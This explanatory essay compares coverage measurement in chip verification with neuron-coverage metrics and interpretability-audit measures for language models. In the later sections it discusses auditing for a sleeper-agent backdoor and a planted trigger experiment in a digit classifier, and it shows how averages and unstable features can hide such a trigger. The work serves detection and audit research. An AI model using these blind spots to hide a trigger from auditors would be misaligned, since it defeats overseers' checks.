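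The holes in the top row may be impossible to fill. Suppose only one unit reads from this queue, and the designer has wired that unit so that it cannot send a read request while the queue is empty. Then no test of the chip can reach these two combinations, and the engineer writes a waiver listing the two bins, the reason, and the line of RTL that makes them unreachable. OpenTitan requires designers to approve each waiver and suggests standard labels for the reasons. The labels are for items that are unreachable, belong to a feature the chip doesn't support, are covered in another test environment, or are so hard to hit and so unlikely to matter that the team accepts the risk.

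After the waiver, the list has ten items, and the tests have hit all of them. The same tests therefore give 83.3% coverage with the waived items in the total and 100% without them. The waiver also depends on the wiring, so a team that reuses the queue beside a unit that can read at any time has to reopen both holes.

Every simulation begins with a reset, which fills the reset bin without testing whether a reset clears the queue, because the queue is still empty. Litterick's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Coverage* reports that engineers very commonly count this initial reset by mistake, and recommends leaving it out. The engineer therefore redefines the bin as "a reset arrives while the queue holds at least one number", and the count drops to zero. A short test that writes 5 and 7, resets the queue, writes 9, and then reads will fill the bin. If the read returns 5, the reset did not clear the queue.

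Real queues can need longer lists. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) uses 36 bins for a queue whose two ends run on different clocks. The basic tests hit 33 bins (91.7%), and an AI agent then wrote tests that hit the other three. Vedantam treats "the queue reached this state" and "the data was right" as separate claims because the coverage record supports only the first.

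### Counting the checks

An assertion can also pass without checking anything. For the queue, an engineer might write, "If the queue is full and there is no read, a write changes nothing." Whenever the queue isn't full, the condition is false and the assertion passes, which engineers call a vacuous pass. Assertion coverage therefore includes whether each assertion's condition has ever been true.

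*Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) gives an example from a chip design for running language models. Two assertions required a response to stay unchanged while the receiver was not ready. The test environment was always ready, so the simulator recorded about 204,000 attempts and no failures but never actually checked the requirement.

Even a real pass may leave some allowed outcomes untested. Litterick describes an assertion that "A must cause B or C", which passes in every test even if C has never happened. Engineers have to add a cover point for each outcome to find out whether it has occurred.

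### How the combinations multiply

Crosses are where functional coverage gets expensive. Eder, in *Coverage Part II*, describes a unit that passes commands between processors and a cache. It has 31 commands, 16 responses, 2 internal pipelines, 8 processors and 2 command generators per processor chip, so the full cross has

31 × 16 × 2 × 8 × 2 = 15,872 combinations.

Most of the combinations cannot legally occur. For example, each command allows only some of the responses, and some commands use only one pipeline. After such restrictions are applied, 1,968 combinations remain. Engineers often don't know exactly which combinations are legal, so they start from their best understanding and correct the list as results come in. If a test produces a combination they had ruled out, either the list or the design is wrong.

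The list grows quickly even if the engineer crosses only two conditions at a time. Two hundred conditions form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. But one test can cover many pairs at once. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) applies this to a design that customers can configure in 256 ways. The settings form 86 pairs of values, and 16 configurations are enough to cover every pair. The method relies on earlier findings that most faults depend on one setting or on two together, so it doesn't guarantee catching a fault that depends on three.

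Random tests are much less efficient than selected tests at covering a large cross. *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (2022) reports on a unit with about 6,000 crossed items in almost 200 groups. Engineers would need about two million random tests to hit them all, but about 3,000 selected tests were enough.

Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to list. *Navigating The Functional Coverage Black Hole* (Sprott, Marriott and Graham) recommends "ruthless prioritization", starting with the functions that matter most to the product and carry the most risk. It warns against doing low-priority items first because they are easy, which it says happens a lot. At the chip designer Arm, Chattar sorted functional items into tiers (*Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead*, 2020). Tests had to hit every item in the top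 tier, but coverage of the next tier could stop in the high 90s of percent if engineers explained every item the tests missed.

### The Pentium 4's two and a half million conditions

In research papers these lists tend to be short. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025) found a median of 433 items for functional coverage. By contrast, Bentley reports that by tape-out Intel's team was tracking almost 2.5 million conditions inside individual units of the Pentium 4 and had hit almost 90% of them. The team was also tracking more than 250,000 conditions that involved several units, and had hit 75% of those.

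So Intel sent the design to the factory with roughly 250,000 holes inside units and more than 60,000 between them. The lower coverage between units is unsurprising, because the processor reorders the steps of its instructions and a test program therefore has little control over what two distant units do at the same moment. Bentley compares trying to control them to "pushing on a piece of string". To get better control, the team built separate test environments for six groups of related units, where engineers could trigger a particular situation directly.

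The team used the number of clock cycles simulated, the coverage gained and the bugs found as a combined, rough gauge of whether the design was ready. It did not treat any single percentage as a pass mark. Without coverage, engineers running random tests could not have told whether another billion cycles had reached anything new.

The architecture tests reached less than 10% of the microcode paths, which shows how individually sensible decisions can leave a large gap in coverage. The full-chip simulation ran at only about three clock ticks a second, so each test writer saved time by avoiding slow events such as page faults. Because nearly everyone did the same, the suite missed many of the paths for those events, and the bugs in them went unnoticed until a tool counted the paths.

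### When the percentage misleads

A coverage figure can fall when a design improves. In the graphics processor that Moussa and colleagues verified, the reset signal passed through a relay whose output was undefined until the first clock tick. Until then, the modules behind the relay ran their normal code when they should have been held in reset, and the simulator counted the branches they took as covered. After Moussa and colleagues fixed the relay, branch coverage dropped from 95.1% to 94.5%. They consider the lower figure correct, but call the difference only indicative because something else also changed between the measurements.

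They had found the fault by restoring assertions that had failed when they first set up the simulation. To get the simulation running, they had changed the assertions to ignore undefined values, and they left them that way for months. The fault slightly raised the coverage percentage, so they saw no reason there to look again.

A coverage figure can also rise without any new testing. On Shashank's accelerator, the tests reached 87.94% code coverage, and waivers reviewed by engineers raised it to 94.96%. Much of the increase came from the state machines, whose coverage rose from about 71% to 100%. The tool counts a reset from a given state only if it arrives while the machine is in that state, and some states last a single clock tick. Shashank waived 54 of these resets, reasoning that the tests couldn't control the timing and that separate tests had shown resets working in every part of the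 accelerator. Lines and branches that no test had reached stayed in the total.

These reasons are plausible, and Shashank publishes both figures. But someone who saw only the 94.96% would not know that seven percentage points came from shortening the list. Arm's targets address this by requiring tests to cover 95% of lines and branches and engineers to account for 100% of them.

Waivers can be wrong. Moussa and colleagues had a program generate each waiver along with the line of RTL that justified it, and a second check rejected any waiver for an item that a test had actually hit. The first time they ran this check, it caught two faulty waivers, one of which had been in use for weeks. They left items that a test could reach but hadn't in the total as holes.

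Functional coverage depends even more on the people who write the list. Litterick, drawing on projects at many companies, argues that engineers investigate holes but rarely check whether the hits are real. For example, a test may write ten values to a configuration register while the chip uses only one of them. If the engineer counts values when they are written, all ten appear covered. This kind of mistake is easy to overlook because an error in the coverage list, unlike a broken test or checker, usually causes no visible failures.

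Bins that are too wide can also make coverage look better than it is. Litterick mentions a graphics design with a function for drawing arcs. Its tests had never used a length or radius of zero, but coverage looked good because zero had no bin of its own. When the team reviewed the list of bins with the software developers and added one for zero, it had to test a wider range of values, and the new tests exposed several important bugs.

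Comparing functional coverage with code coverage can reveal some of these mistakes. Eder suggests that if functional coverage is high and code coverage is low, the list probably omits something the design does, or the design contains code that can never run. If code coverage is high and functional coverage is low, the tests have run the code but haven't yet covered the corner cases and combinations.

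High figures for both still don't guarantee a correct chip. *ISAAC* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 2,600 errata, or published faults in released chips, across Intel's and AMD's processor families. In one of them, an AMD processor may fail to stop when a program writes to an address that a debugger is watching. This happens only under particular internal timing conditions, when the write crosses a boundary between two 4-kilobyte blocks of memory and the watched address lies beyond the boundary. A test suite could cover writes across boundaries, debugger stops and many different timings separately without producing this combination. The count doesn't come with coverage figures for each chip, so it is evidence that faults survive extensive verification, but it doesn't measure how many lie in code that the tests had covered.

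### Holes that lead to the next test

The Pentium 4 team's work on clock gating shows how coverage can reveal omissions in a design. Every unit had a written plan for saving power, and engineers used these plans to compile a master list of about 350 conditions under which a clock should stop. Because the list came from the plans, it didn't depend on what the designers had remembered to build. If a condition on the list was missing from the RTL, it would never occur in any test, and engineers would see a hole in coverage. If the condition was missing from the list too, it would be what Sprott and colleagues call "simply invisible".

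For each condition, the engineers wrote a small checker that reported whether the condition occurred and whether the clock stopped when it should. Nobody had to judge the results by hand, so the team could repeat the checks throughout development and notice if a later change had undone a power saving. They ran existing tests first, then wrote new ones for the conditions that the existing tests missed. The team filed over 200 bugs, and clock gating worked fully on the first chips.

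When there are thousands of holes, engineers look for patterns before writing tests. Eder's *Coverage Part III* gives an example with two quantities, X and Y, that each run from 0 to 9. Tests have covered 70 of the 100 combinations, and the other 30 look random in a list. A grid shows that ten of them are all the combinations in which Y is 2, and that nine more form a block where X and Y are both between 6 and 8. The engineer can then ask why Y is never 2, and one correction may replace ten tests. *Debugging Functional Coverage Models* extends this analysis to many crosses at once and ranks the holes by how much closing them would raise coverage.

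Sometimes the cause lies outside the design. In another of Eder's examples, coverage stopped rising at 64% after 25,000 tests because of problems in the test generator and in the instructions engineers had given it, so more tests of the same kind would have added nothing. Similarly, Moussa and colleagues ran 90 additional random programs and closed no functional bins. They then generated 57 programs aimed at particular holes. Some of these made threads split into nested groups, which closed one hole that 50 random programs had missed.

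Other tests had several threads request the same memory bank in the same clock tick, but the corresponding bin stayed empty. The team checked the RTL and found that the bin counted only accepted requests. The hardware accepts just one request per bank in each tick, so no test could have filled the bin. After the team changed it to count requests on arrival, it recorded 169 conflicts.

One operation in Shashank's accelerator collects scattered pieces of data, using a list of positions that it loads into an internal queue. The operation worked for lists of up to 64 positions, but a longer list made the accelerator refill the queue, and the refill flooded it with duplicates. Tests written to raise coverage included a longer list, which exposed the fault.

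## Why counting active neurons did not give neural networks a useful coverage measure

A trained network runs on ordinary software, so engineers can measure how much of that code their tests have run. This figure is useless for judging the network, because the software does the same multiplications and additions for almost any input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks it tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The paper proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines of code. Other researchers spent several years refining the idea, mostly on small image classifiers. Their measures are no longer in use, but an auditor deciding what to count in a language model may well think of neurons first, and would run into the same problems.

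### Neuron coverage on four neurons

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold *t*. If *out*(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on test *x*, then

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with *out*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test *x*) / (number of all neurons).

Take a tiny network whose input is the brightness of two pixels, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It has four neurons:

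*n*₁ = max(0, *x*), *n*₂ = max(0, *y*), *n*₃ = max(0, *x* − *y*), *n*₄ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1.5).

Three tests give these outputs:

| Test (*x*, *y*) | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0, the first two tests cover three of the four neurons (75%), and the third test raises coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, all three tests cover only 75%, and no further test can raise that, because *n*₄ never exceeds 0.5. An engineer can work that out in a network this small and write a waiver, but in a network with thousands of neurons, nobody can easily tell whether a neuron is unreachable or the tests have missed it.

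Pei and colleagues also wrote a program to raise neuron coverage. It started from an input on which several similar networks agreed, then adjusted the input until one network gave a different answer from the others and a previously inactive neuron became active. The disagreement served as the oracle. Across 15 networks, the program found thousands of errors. One steering network correctly turned left in one picture but turned right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker copy. The generated tests had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. But the program searched for disagreement as well as coverage, so its success doesn't show that activating more neurons helped. Pei and colleagues noted that high neuron coverage alone might not expose many errors.

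### The successors

Neuron coverage at a low threshold is too easy to achieve. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, found that a tenth of the standard test set was enough for LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, to reach its maximum neuron coverage. Researchers therefore looked for metrics with more items to cover.

One measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that tests reach. If *n*₁ ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data and *k* is 5, its outputs in the table (1, 0.3 and 1) fall in two of the five sections, or 40%.

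Neuron boundary coverage gives each neuron two items to cover, an output above its highest in training and an output below its lowest. Suppose *n*₄ never exceeded 0.3 in training, and the other three neurons covered their whole range from 0 to 1. The third test takes *n*₄ to 0.5, which covers one of the eight items (12.5%). The four lower items are unreachable because these neurons never output less than 0. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper items, so here it is one of four (25%). Usman and colleagues found that boundary coverage was below 1% for three networks on the standard test set for handwritten digits, because the test images closely resemble the training images.

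Researchers also adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion used for aviation software. If a program applies the brakes when the wheels are down and the aircraft is on the ground, testers must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For a network, testers look for two inputs between which one neuron changes sign, the others in its layer don't, and a chosen neuron in the next layer also changes sign. Looser variants accept a large change in value instead. Usman and colleagues ran the same test set on another digit classifier, LeNet-1, and got 5.77% coverage with the strictest variant and 100% with the loosest.

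NLC, a measure from 2023, has no list of items at all. For each layer it adds up

Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|,

where the covariance, cov, measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together across the tests. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. If a neuron outputs 0 on one test and 4 on another, its variance is 4, and a third test with an output of 2 lowers it to about 2.7. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, point out that adding tests can therefore reduce NLC, which can't happen when tests tick items off a list. A variant called NLC+ ignores any test that would lower the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests.

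### Coverage compared with errors found

Supporters of these measures had shown that coverage rises when testers add adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network go wrong. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of these alterations from the effect of a larger test set. They started with 5,000 ordinary photographs, which reached 58.53% of the sections in an image classifier. Adding 5,000 adversarial photographs raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary ones raised it to 64.50%.

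For nine pairings of a network with a dataset, they then built hundreds of test sets of the same size, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and checked whether sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. For section coverage, the correlation was at least moderately positive in 3.45% of cases and negative in 44.83%. Strong activation coverage did best among the measures that count neurons, but was at least moderately correlated in only 17.24% of cases. The measures also contradicted each other. On one steering network, tests with part of the picture blocked out gave a correlation of −0.99 for section coverage and 0.81 for strong activation coverage.

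Chen and colleagues also tried test sets of only ordinary inputs and compared coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. They found no significant correlation in 73.77% of cases and at most a weak one in the rest. This result counts against coverage less than it seems to, because ordinary inputs caused so few errors that the test sets hardly differed in error rate.

The most promising measure in the study was surprise coverage. Instead of counting neurons, it compares a network's activations on each test with those on its training data, then measures how much of the range from familiar to surprising the tests have reached. One version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs on five of the nine pairings, but it was very sensitive to its settings. For one digit classifier and one kind of attack, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 when Chen and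 colleagues lowered the upper limit of the range to exclude the most surprising tenth of the values.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether high coverage indicates a robust network. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each on three sets of adversarial inputs, for 100 networks in total. They compared coverage with, among other things, the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before the network's answer can change. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29. They ran the same standard test set on every network trained on a given dataset, so the correlation is across networks, not test sets. This is a reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of quality, but it doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage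 finds more errors in a given network.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether retraining on adversarial inputs that raised coverage more led to a larger gain in robustness. They found no positive correlation for any measure. Working with four datasets and nine networks, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining on generated tests that had raised coverage gave no significantly better results than retraining on tests that had not.

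In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for higher neuron coverage to a standard attack, which follows a network's gradients to find small changes to an input that lead the network to a wrong answer. As Yang and colleagues recount, the reward made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. This suggests that a tester who wants errors should search for them directly, though it doesn't prove that activating new neurons never exposes an error, since a second goal can get in the way of any search. Yang and colleagues also confirmed that gradient-based attacks find more errors than searches guided by coverage.

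Usman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an audit for a hidden trigger. They added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 images used to train a digit classifier, so the network learned to label any digit with the square as a 7. Then they replaced up to a tenth of a clean 1,000-image test set with triggered images. The network's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, but neuron coverage and the MC/DC variants barely changed or dropped. Section and boundary coverage rose. With 100 triggered images in the set, about 65 images pushed one neuron above its training maximum, compared with about one in the clean set. So some of these measures respond to a trigger, but only after the tester has included it in the tests.

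### Results for language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven measures on transformers: neuron coverage, section coverage, the two boundary measures, NLC, NLC+ and a causal measure, which estimates how many of a network's connections show up as cause and effect in the test data. The main results are for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion), all far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Four of the six tasks were classification: sorting news, judging sentiment, matching questions with the same meaning, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

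They counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts as neurons, and averaged each neuron's output over all the words of a text. This keeps the computation manageable, but the average can hide a neuron that is highly active at a single word, as might happen at a trigger.

The study tested whether errors raise coverage by altering copies of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. Some changes left the model's answer unchanged, and others made it wrong. In one question, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" was harmless, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused an error. In decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless copies and 22.1 with the error-causing ones. Overall, the error-causing copies added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones (another passage in the results gives 0.28%).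 Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to help a tester.

Coverage was somewhat more useful for guiding a search. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variations by changing tenses, repeating words and substituting synonyms. Random changes produced 1,589 adversarial texts. When the program also kept variations that raised neuron coverage and changed them again, it produced 1,604. Using boundary coverage gave 1,815, and using both of these and strong activation coverage gave 2,045. That is an increase of 4.56 percentage points over random changes. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but that figure doesn't appear in its results.)

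Coverage may not account for the whole increase. The guided program changed some texts repeatedly, while the random method, as the paper describes it, worked from the originals. Texts changed several times may have moved further from the originals and misled the model for that reason. A fairer comparison would let the random method keep the same number of texts for further changes, but choose them without regard to coverage.

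### Why a neuron is not like a line of code

Each line of RTL has a purpose, so if no test has run the line that handles a full queue, the engineer knows to write a test that fills the queue. A tester who finds an inactive neuron doesn't know what input to try. Pei and colleagues illustrated their idea with neurons labelled "Nose" and "Red", which a photograph of a clown would activate together, but added in a footnote that one can't always assign a particular task to each neuron. If a neuron responds to both legal language and dates, a passage of legal language is enough to cover it, and the tester may never try a date.

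Coverage is also less informative when every test runs nearly every part of a system. A branch that a program doesn't take has no effect on that run, so a test that reaches it for the first time is informative. Usman and colleagues note that every test exercises almost every neuron in a network, and that the network's behaviour changes because the neurons' output values change. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the unaltered texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, so further tests could not increase coverage.

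Raising the threshold lowers coverage, which leaves room for more tests to increase it, but no particular threshold marks the point where a neuron starts to matter. Using the same tests on LeNet-1, Usman and colleagues measured neuron coverage of 100% at a threshold of 0, about 62% at 0.2, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. Coverage of a larger image classifier fell from 99% to 14% when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75. Chip engineers also make debatable choices when they define bins, but they can use the queue's specification to justify a bin for "full". Neither the training process nor any design document justifies choosing 0.5 over 0.75.

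A test can activate a neuron without revealing an error, just as it can run a faulty line of RTL without revealing the fault. But a faulty line gives a wrong result under specific conditions, which engineers can list and test in combination. In a network, an error can come from a slightly different mixture of outputs across thousands of neurons, each of which has been active many times before. The question containing "medicwne", for example, can produce the wrong answer without activating any unusual neuron.

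### Judging the variety of a test set

Defenders of these measures can reply that coverage doesn't count errors, even for chips, and that a tester still needs to know whether a set of inputs is varied or repetitive. The evidence that the measures detect variety is much better. Usman and colleagues built sets of 800 images of digits, with between one and ten different digits in each set. Eleven of their fourteen measures and settings gave the highest coverage for the set with all ten digits. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5% across the sets, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed which ones were narrow.

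Ren and colleagues found the same in language models. They compared a varied set of texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of those texts. Coverage ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Most of the failures involved NLC, NLC+, or neuron coverage at low thresholds.

Ren and colleagues also compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one category raised strong activation coverage only from 29.1% to 32.7%, while 5,000 texts from two categories gave 45.1%. They suggest using coverage to choose a varied sample when there is money to label only some of the texts.

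These were fairly easy tests of the measures, because a person could have told the varied sets from the repetitive ones by reading a few dozen texts. Where the categories are already known, counting them also takes less work than recording activations. Coverage is more useful for a large collection of unlabelled prompts, where it could help an auditor notice that a new batch adds little to the previous one. But a varied set can still omit an important input. For example, coding tasks in many programming languages and on many subjects could score well on all these measures even if none of them contained the sleeper agent's trigger.

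## How to define coverage for an interpretability audit

The main alternatives to counting neurons are to measure the internal activity that a tool can reconstruct, the performance that remains when the model runs on the reconstruction, the concepts the tool has found, the prompts whose computation someone has traced, or the listed behaviours that someone has examined. Each is measured against a different total, so the same audit could truthfully report 99% coverage or 25%.

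### Internal activity reconstructed

A sparse autoencoder turns the activations *h* into a sum of features, *ĥ*, that only approximates them. Researchers usually score the approximation by

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation and ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences. Barez and colleagues propose reporting the fraction after the minus sign, which they call unexplained variance, on prompts that show the behaviour under study.

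Scores of this kind tend to look good. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), autoencoders for several language models recovered more than 70% of the activity at every layer and more than 80% at most layers. That study measured activity from zero rather than from the average, and left out the few text positions with abnormally large activations.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how badly such positions can distort the score. In the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the abnormally large values put almost all of the variance along a single direction. The paper's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

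Suppose the total variance is 1,000 units, and 999 of them lie along the dominant direction. A tool that reproduces this direction perfectly and misses a third of the last unit explains 99.97% of the total. The last unit, which Delisle and Tan call the content, is the part an auditor wants to read. An auditor can avoid the problem by removing the dominant direction before calculating the score.

Even the corrected score weights all variance equally, whether or not it matters to the audit. Researchers also judge natural language autoencoders by the fraction of variance explained, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). These tools use one model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested what happens when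 reconstruction improves.

Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and tested the descriptions during training. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and the period in which a passage was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activations may have replaced details useful to an auditor. In the extreme case, a description could score well on reconstruction by repeating the original text word for word.

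### Performance recovered

An auditor can also run the model on the reconstructed activations and measure how well it still predicts text. The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, which is lower for better predictions. Barez and colleagues define

loss recovery = (*L*(reconstructed) − *L*(ablated)) / (*L*(original) − *L*(ablated)),

where "ablated" means that the auditor has replaced the activations with something uninformative. If the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with all activations set to zero, recovery is 7.6/8.0, or 95%. If the auditor uses average activations instead of zeros and the ablated loss is only 6.0, recovery falls to 3.6/4.0, or 90%, for the same tool and the same model. A report therefore has to name the replacement.

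A stricter test is whether the model still produces the same output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement model" in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original model's feed-forward parts. The transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, reads the activations at each layer and uses a few features to predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and later ones. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next word fragment as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure describes fairly hard cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

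Two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues corrected the replacement model to match the original exactly on one prompt, then made the same change to the activations in both. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

Loss recovery is also an average over the text the auditor chose, so it can hide rare faults. If one prompt in a million contained the sleeper agent's trigger, a reconstruction that never reproduced the insecure code would score almost as well as one that did.

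### Concepts found

Counting concepts seems closer to what an auditor wants to know. The formula is simple:

concept coverage = (listed concepts for which the tool has a matching feature) / (all listed concepts).

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model represents. The features in an interpretability tool's dictionary are a poor substitute because they depend on how someone trained the tool. If auditors have labelled 80% of those features, they haven't necessarily covered 80% of the model's concepts.

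Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. They counted two features from different runs as a match if they pointed in nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features had no match in another run. Of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, 47 had no match.

The dominant direction is the main cause of this. An autoencoder can build the activation (10, 0) as 5 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1), or as 5 × (1, 2) + 5 × (1, −2). The second numbers cancel in both cases, and each training run may learn a different pair. Removing one feature leaves the other's second number uncancelled, which disrupts the model and makes the removed feature look important.

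When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but the share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. An auditor can therefore make the most influential features much more reliable, but about a third or more of the dictionary will still differ from one run to the next.

Larger dictionaries can be less stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared runs at three dictionary sizes and found matches for 91.8% of features at size 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause.

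The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) are more reassuring. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature had little effect by itself. Groups of unstable features also tended to span the same few directions in every run, though each run divided those directions up differently. This fits with Delisle and Tan, who found the reversal only at the very top of the importance ranking.

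It is less reassuring for an auditor looking for a hidden trigger. Gerasimov and colleagues report that unstable features respond mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text, and a trigger may be such a pattern. Keeping only the features that recur in every run would give the auditor a more dependable list, but might discard the feature that responds to the trigger.

The number of features can also change when the model does not. Barez and colleagues describe how one feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. In another example, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. In the same way, a feature labelled "insecure code" could miss one common type of vulnerability. Some features never activate, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder these can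 make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary. If 300,000 of a million features are inactive and an auditor has labelled 560,000 of the others, the labelled share is 56% or 80%, depending on whether the total includes the inactive features.

The measure works better when the list comes from outside the tool. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used 100 prompts that ask for a capital in two steps. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, a model can first work out that the state is Texas. Another language model grouped the active features using descriptions of them. For 97 of the 100 prompts, one group corresponded to the intermediate step. The 97% is meaningful, but the researchers knew which step to look for in every prompt.

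Someone also has to read the features. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has 235 active features per word fragment on average, so a transcript of 1,000 fragments produces about 235,000 activations to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an autoencoder that takes the average activation over a whole conversation turn and returns one short list of features for that turn. A language model acting as judge preferred these lists 77% of the time as a complete description of the turn. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using these lists, compared with 95% using features for individual fragments. Averaging helps an auditor survey many conversations, but it can lose a detail that occurs at a single word.

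### Prompts traced

Instead of listing a model's concepts, an auditor can take a set of prompts and try to explain each answer:

tracing rate = (prompts with a satisfactory explanation) / (prompts attempted).

The best-known figure comes from attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features in the model itself, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

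"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this was difficult to quantify precisely. Even in those cases, they believed they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure is a judgement by the people who built the method, on prompts they chose.

In about half the poems it examined, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for a rhyming word before the model began the line that ended with it. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. Chip engineers can read the RTL to find out whether a missing event was possible, but when a prompt goes unexplained, an auditor often can't tell whether the tool missed a mechanism or the model didn't use one.

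Ameisen and colleagues also score each graph by how much of it runs through features rather than "error nodes", which represent activity the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Their completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features. Their replacement score counts only explanations that are complete from prompt to output. Graphs from the 10-million-feature transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

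These scores also depend on how much of the graph the researchers keep. Keeping fewer nodes made one graph easier to understand, but its completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

An unhelpful explanation can also get a good score, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from, with 1945 as option (B). According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature for "B" was active on the correct option. The graph did not show how the model had identified the correct option.

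*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a later figure for realistic tasks, using a different method on small open models. The team collected 926 wrong answers from four benchmarks and searched each for the first wrong word fragment and an alternative that would have corrected the answer. They found a clear pair in about 196 cases (21%), with rates from 17% to 41% across benchmarks.

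The researchers then traced the model's preference for the wrong fragment back to the words of the prompt. On three benchmarks, this explained most of the clear cases, often by showing that the model had given too little weight to an important instruction. Many of the maths errors remained unexplained. The method explained less than 21% of all failures, though counting only the clear cases would give a much higher rate. The result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure of a quarter, because the models, the prompts and the standard for an explanation all differ.

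### Prompts on which the explanation matters

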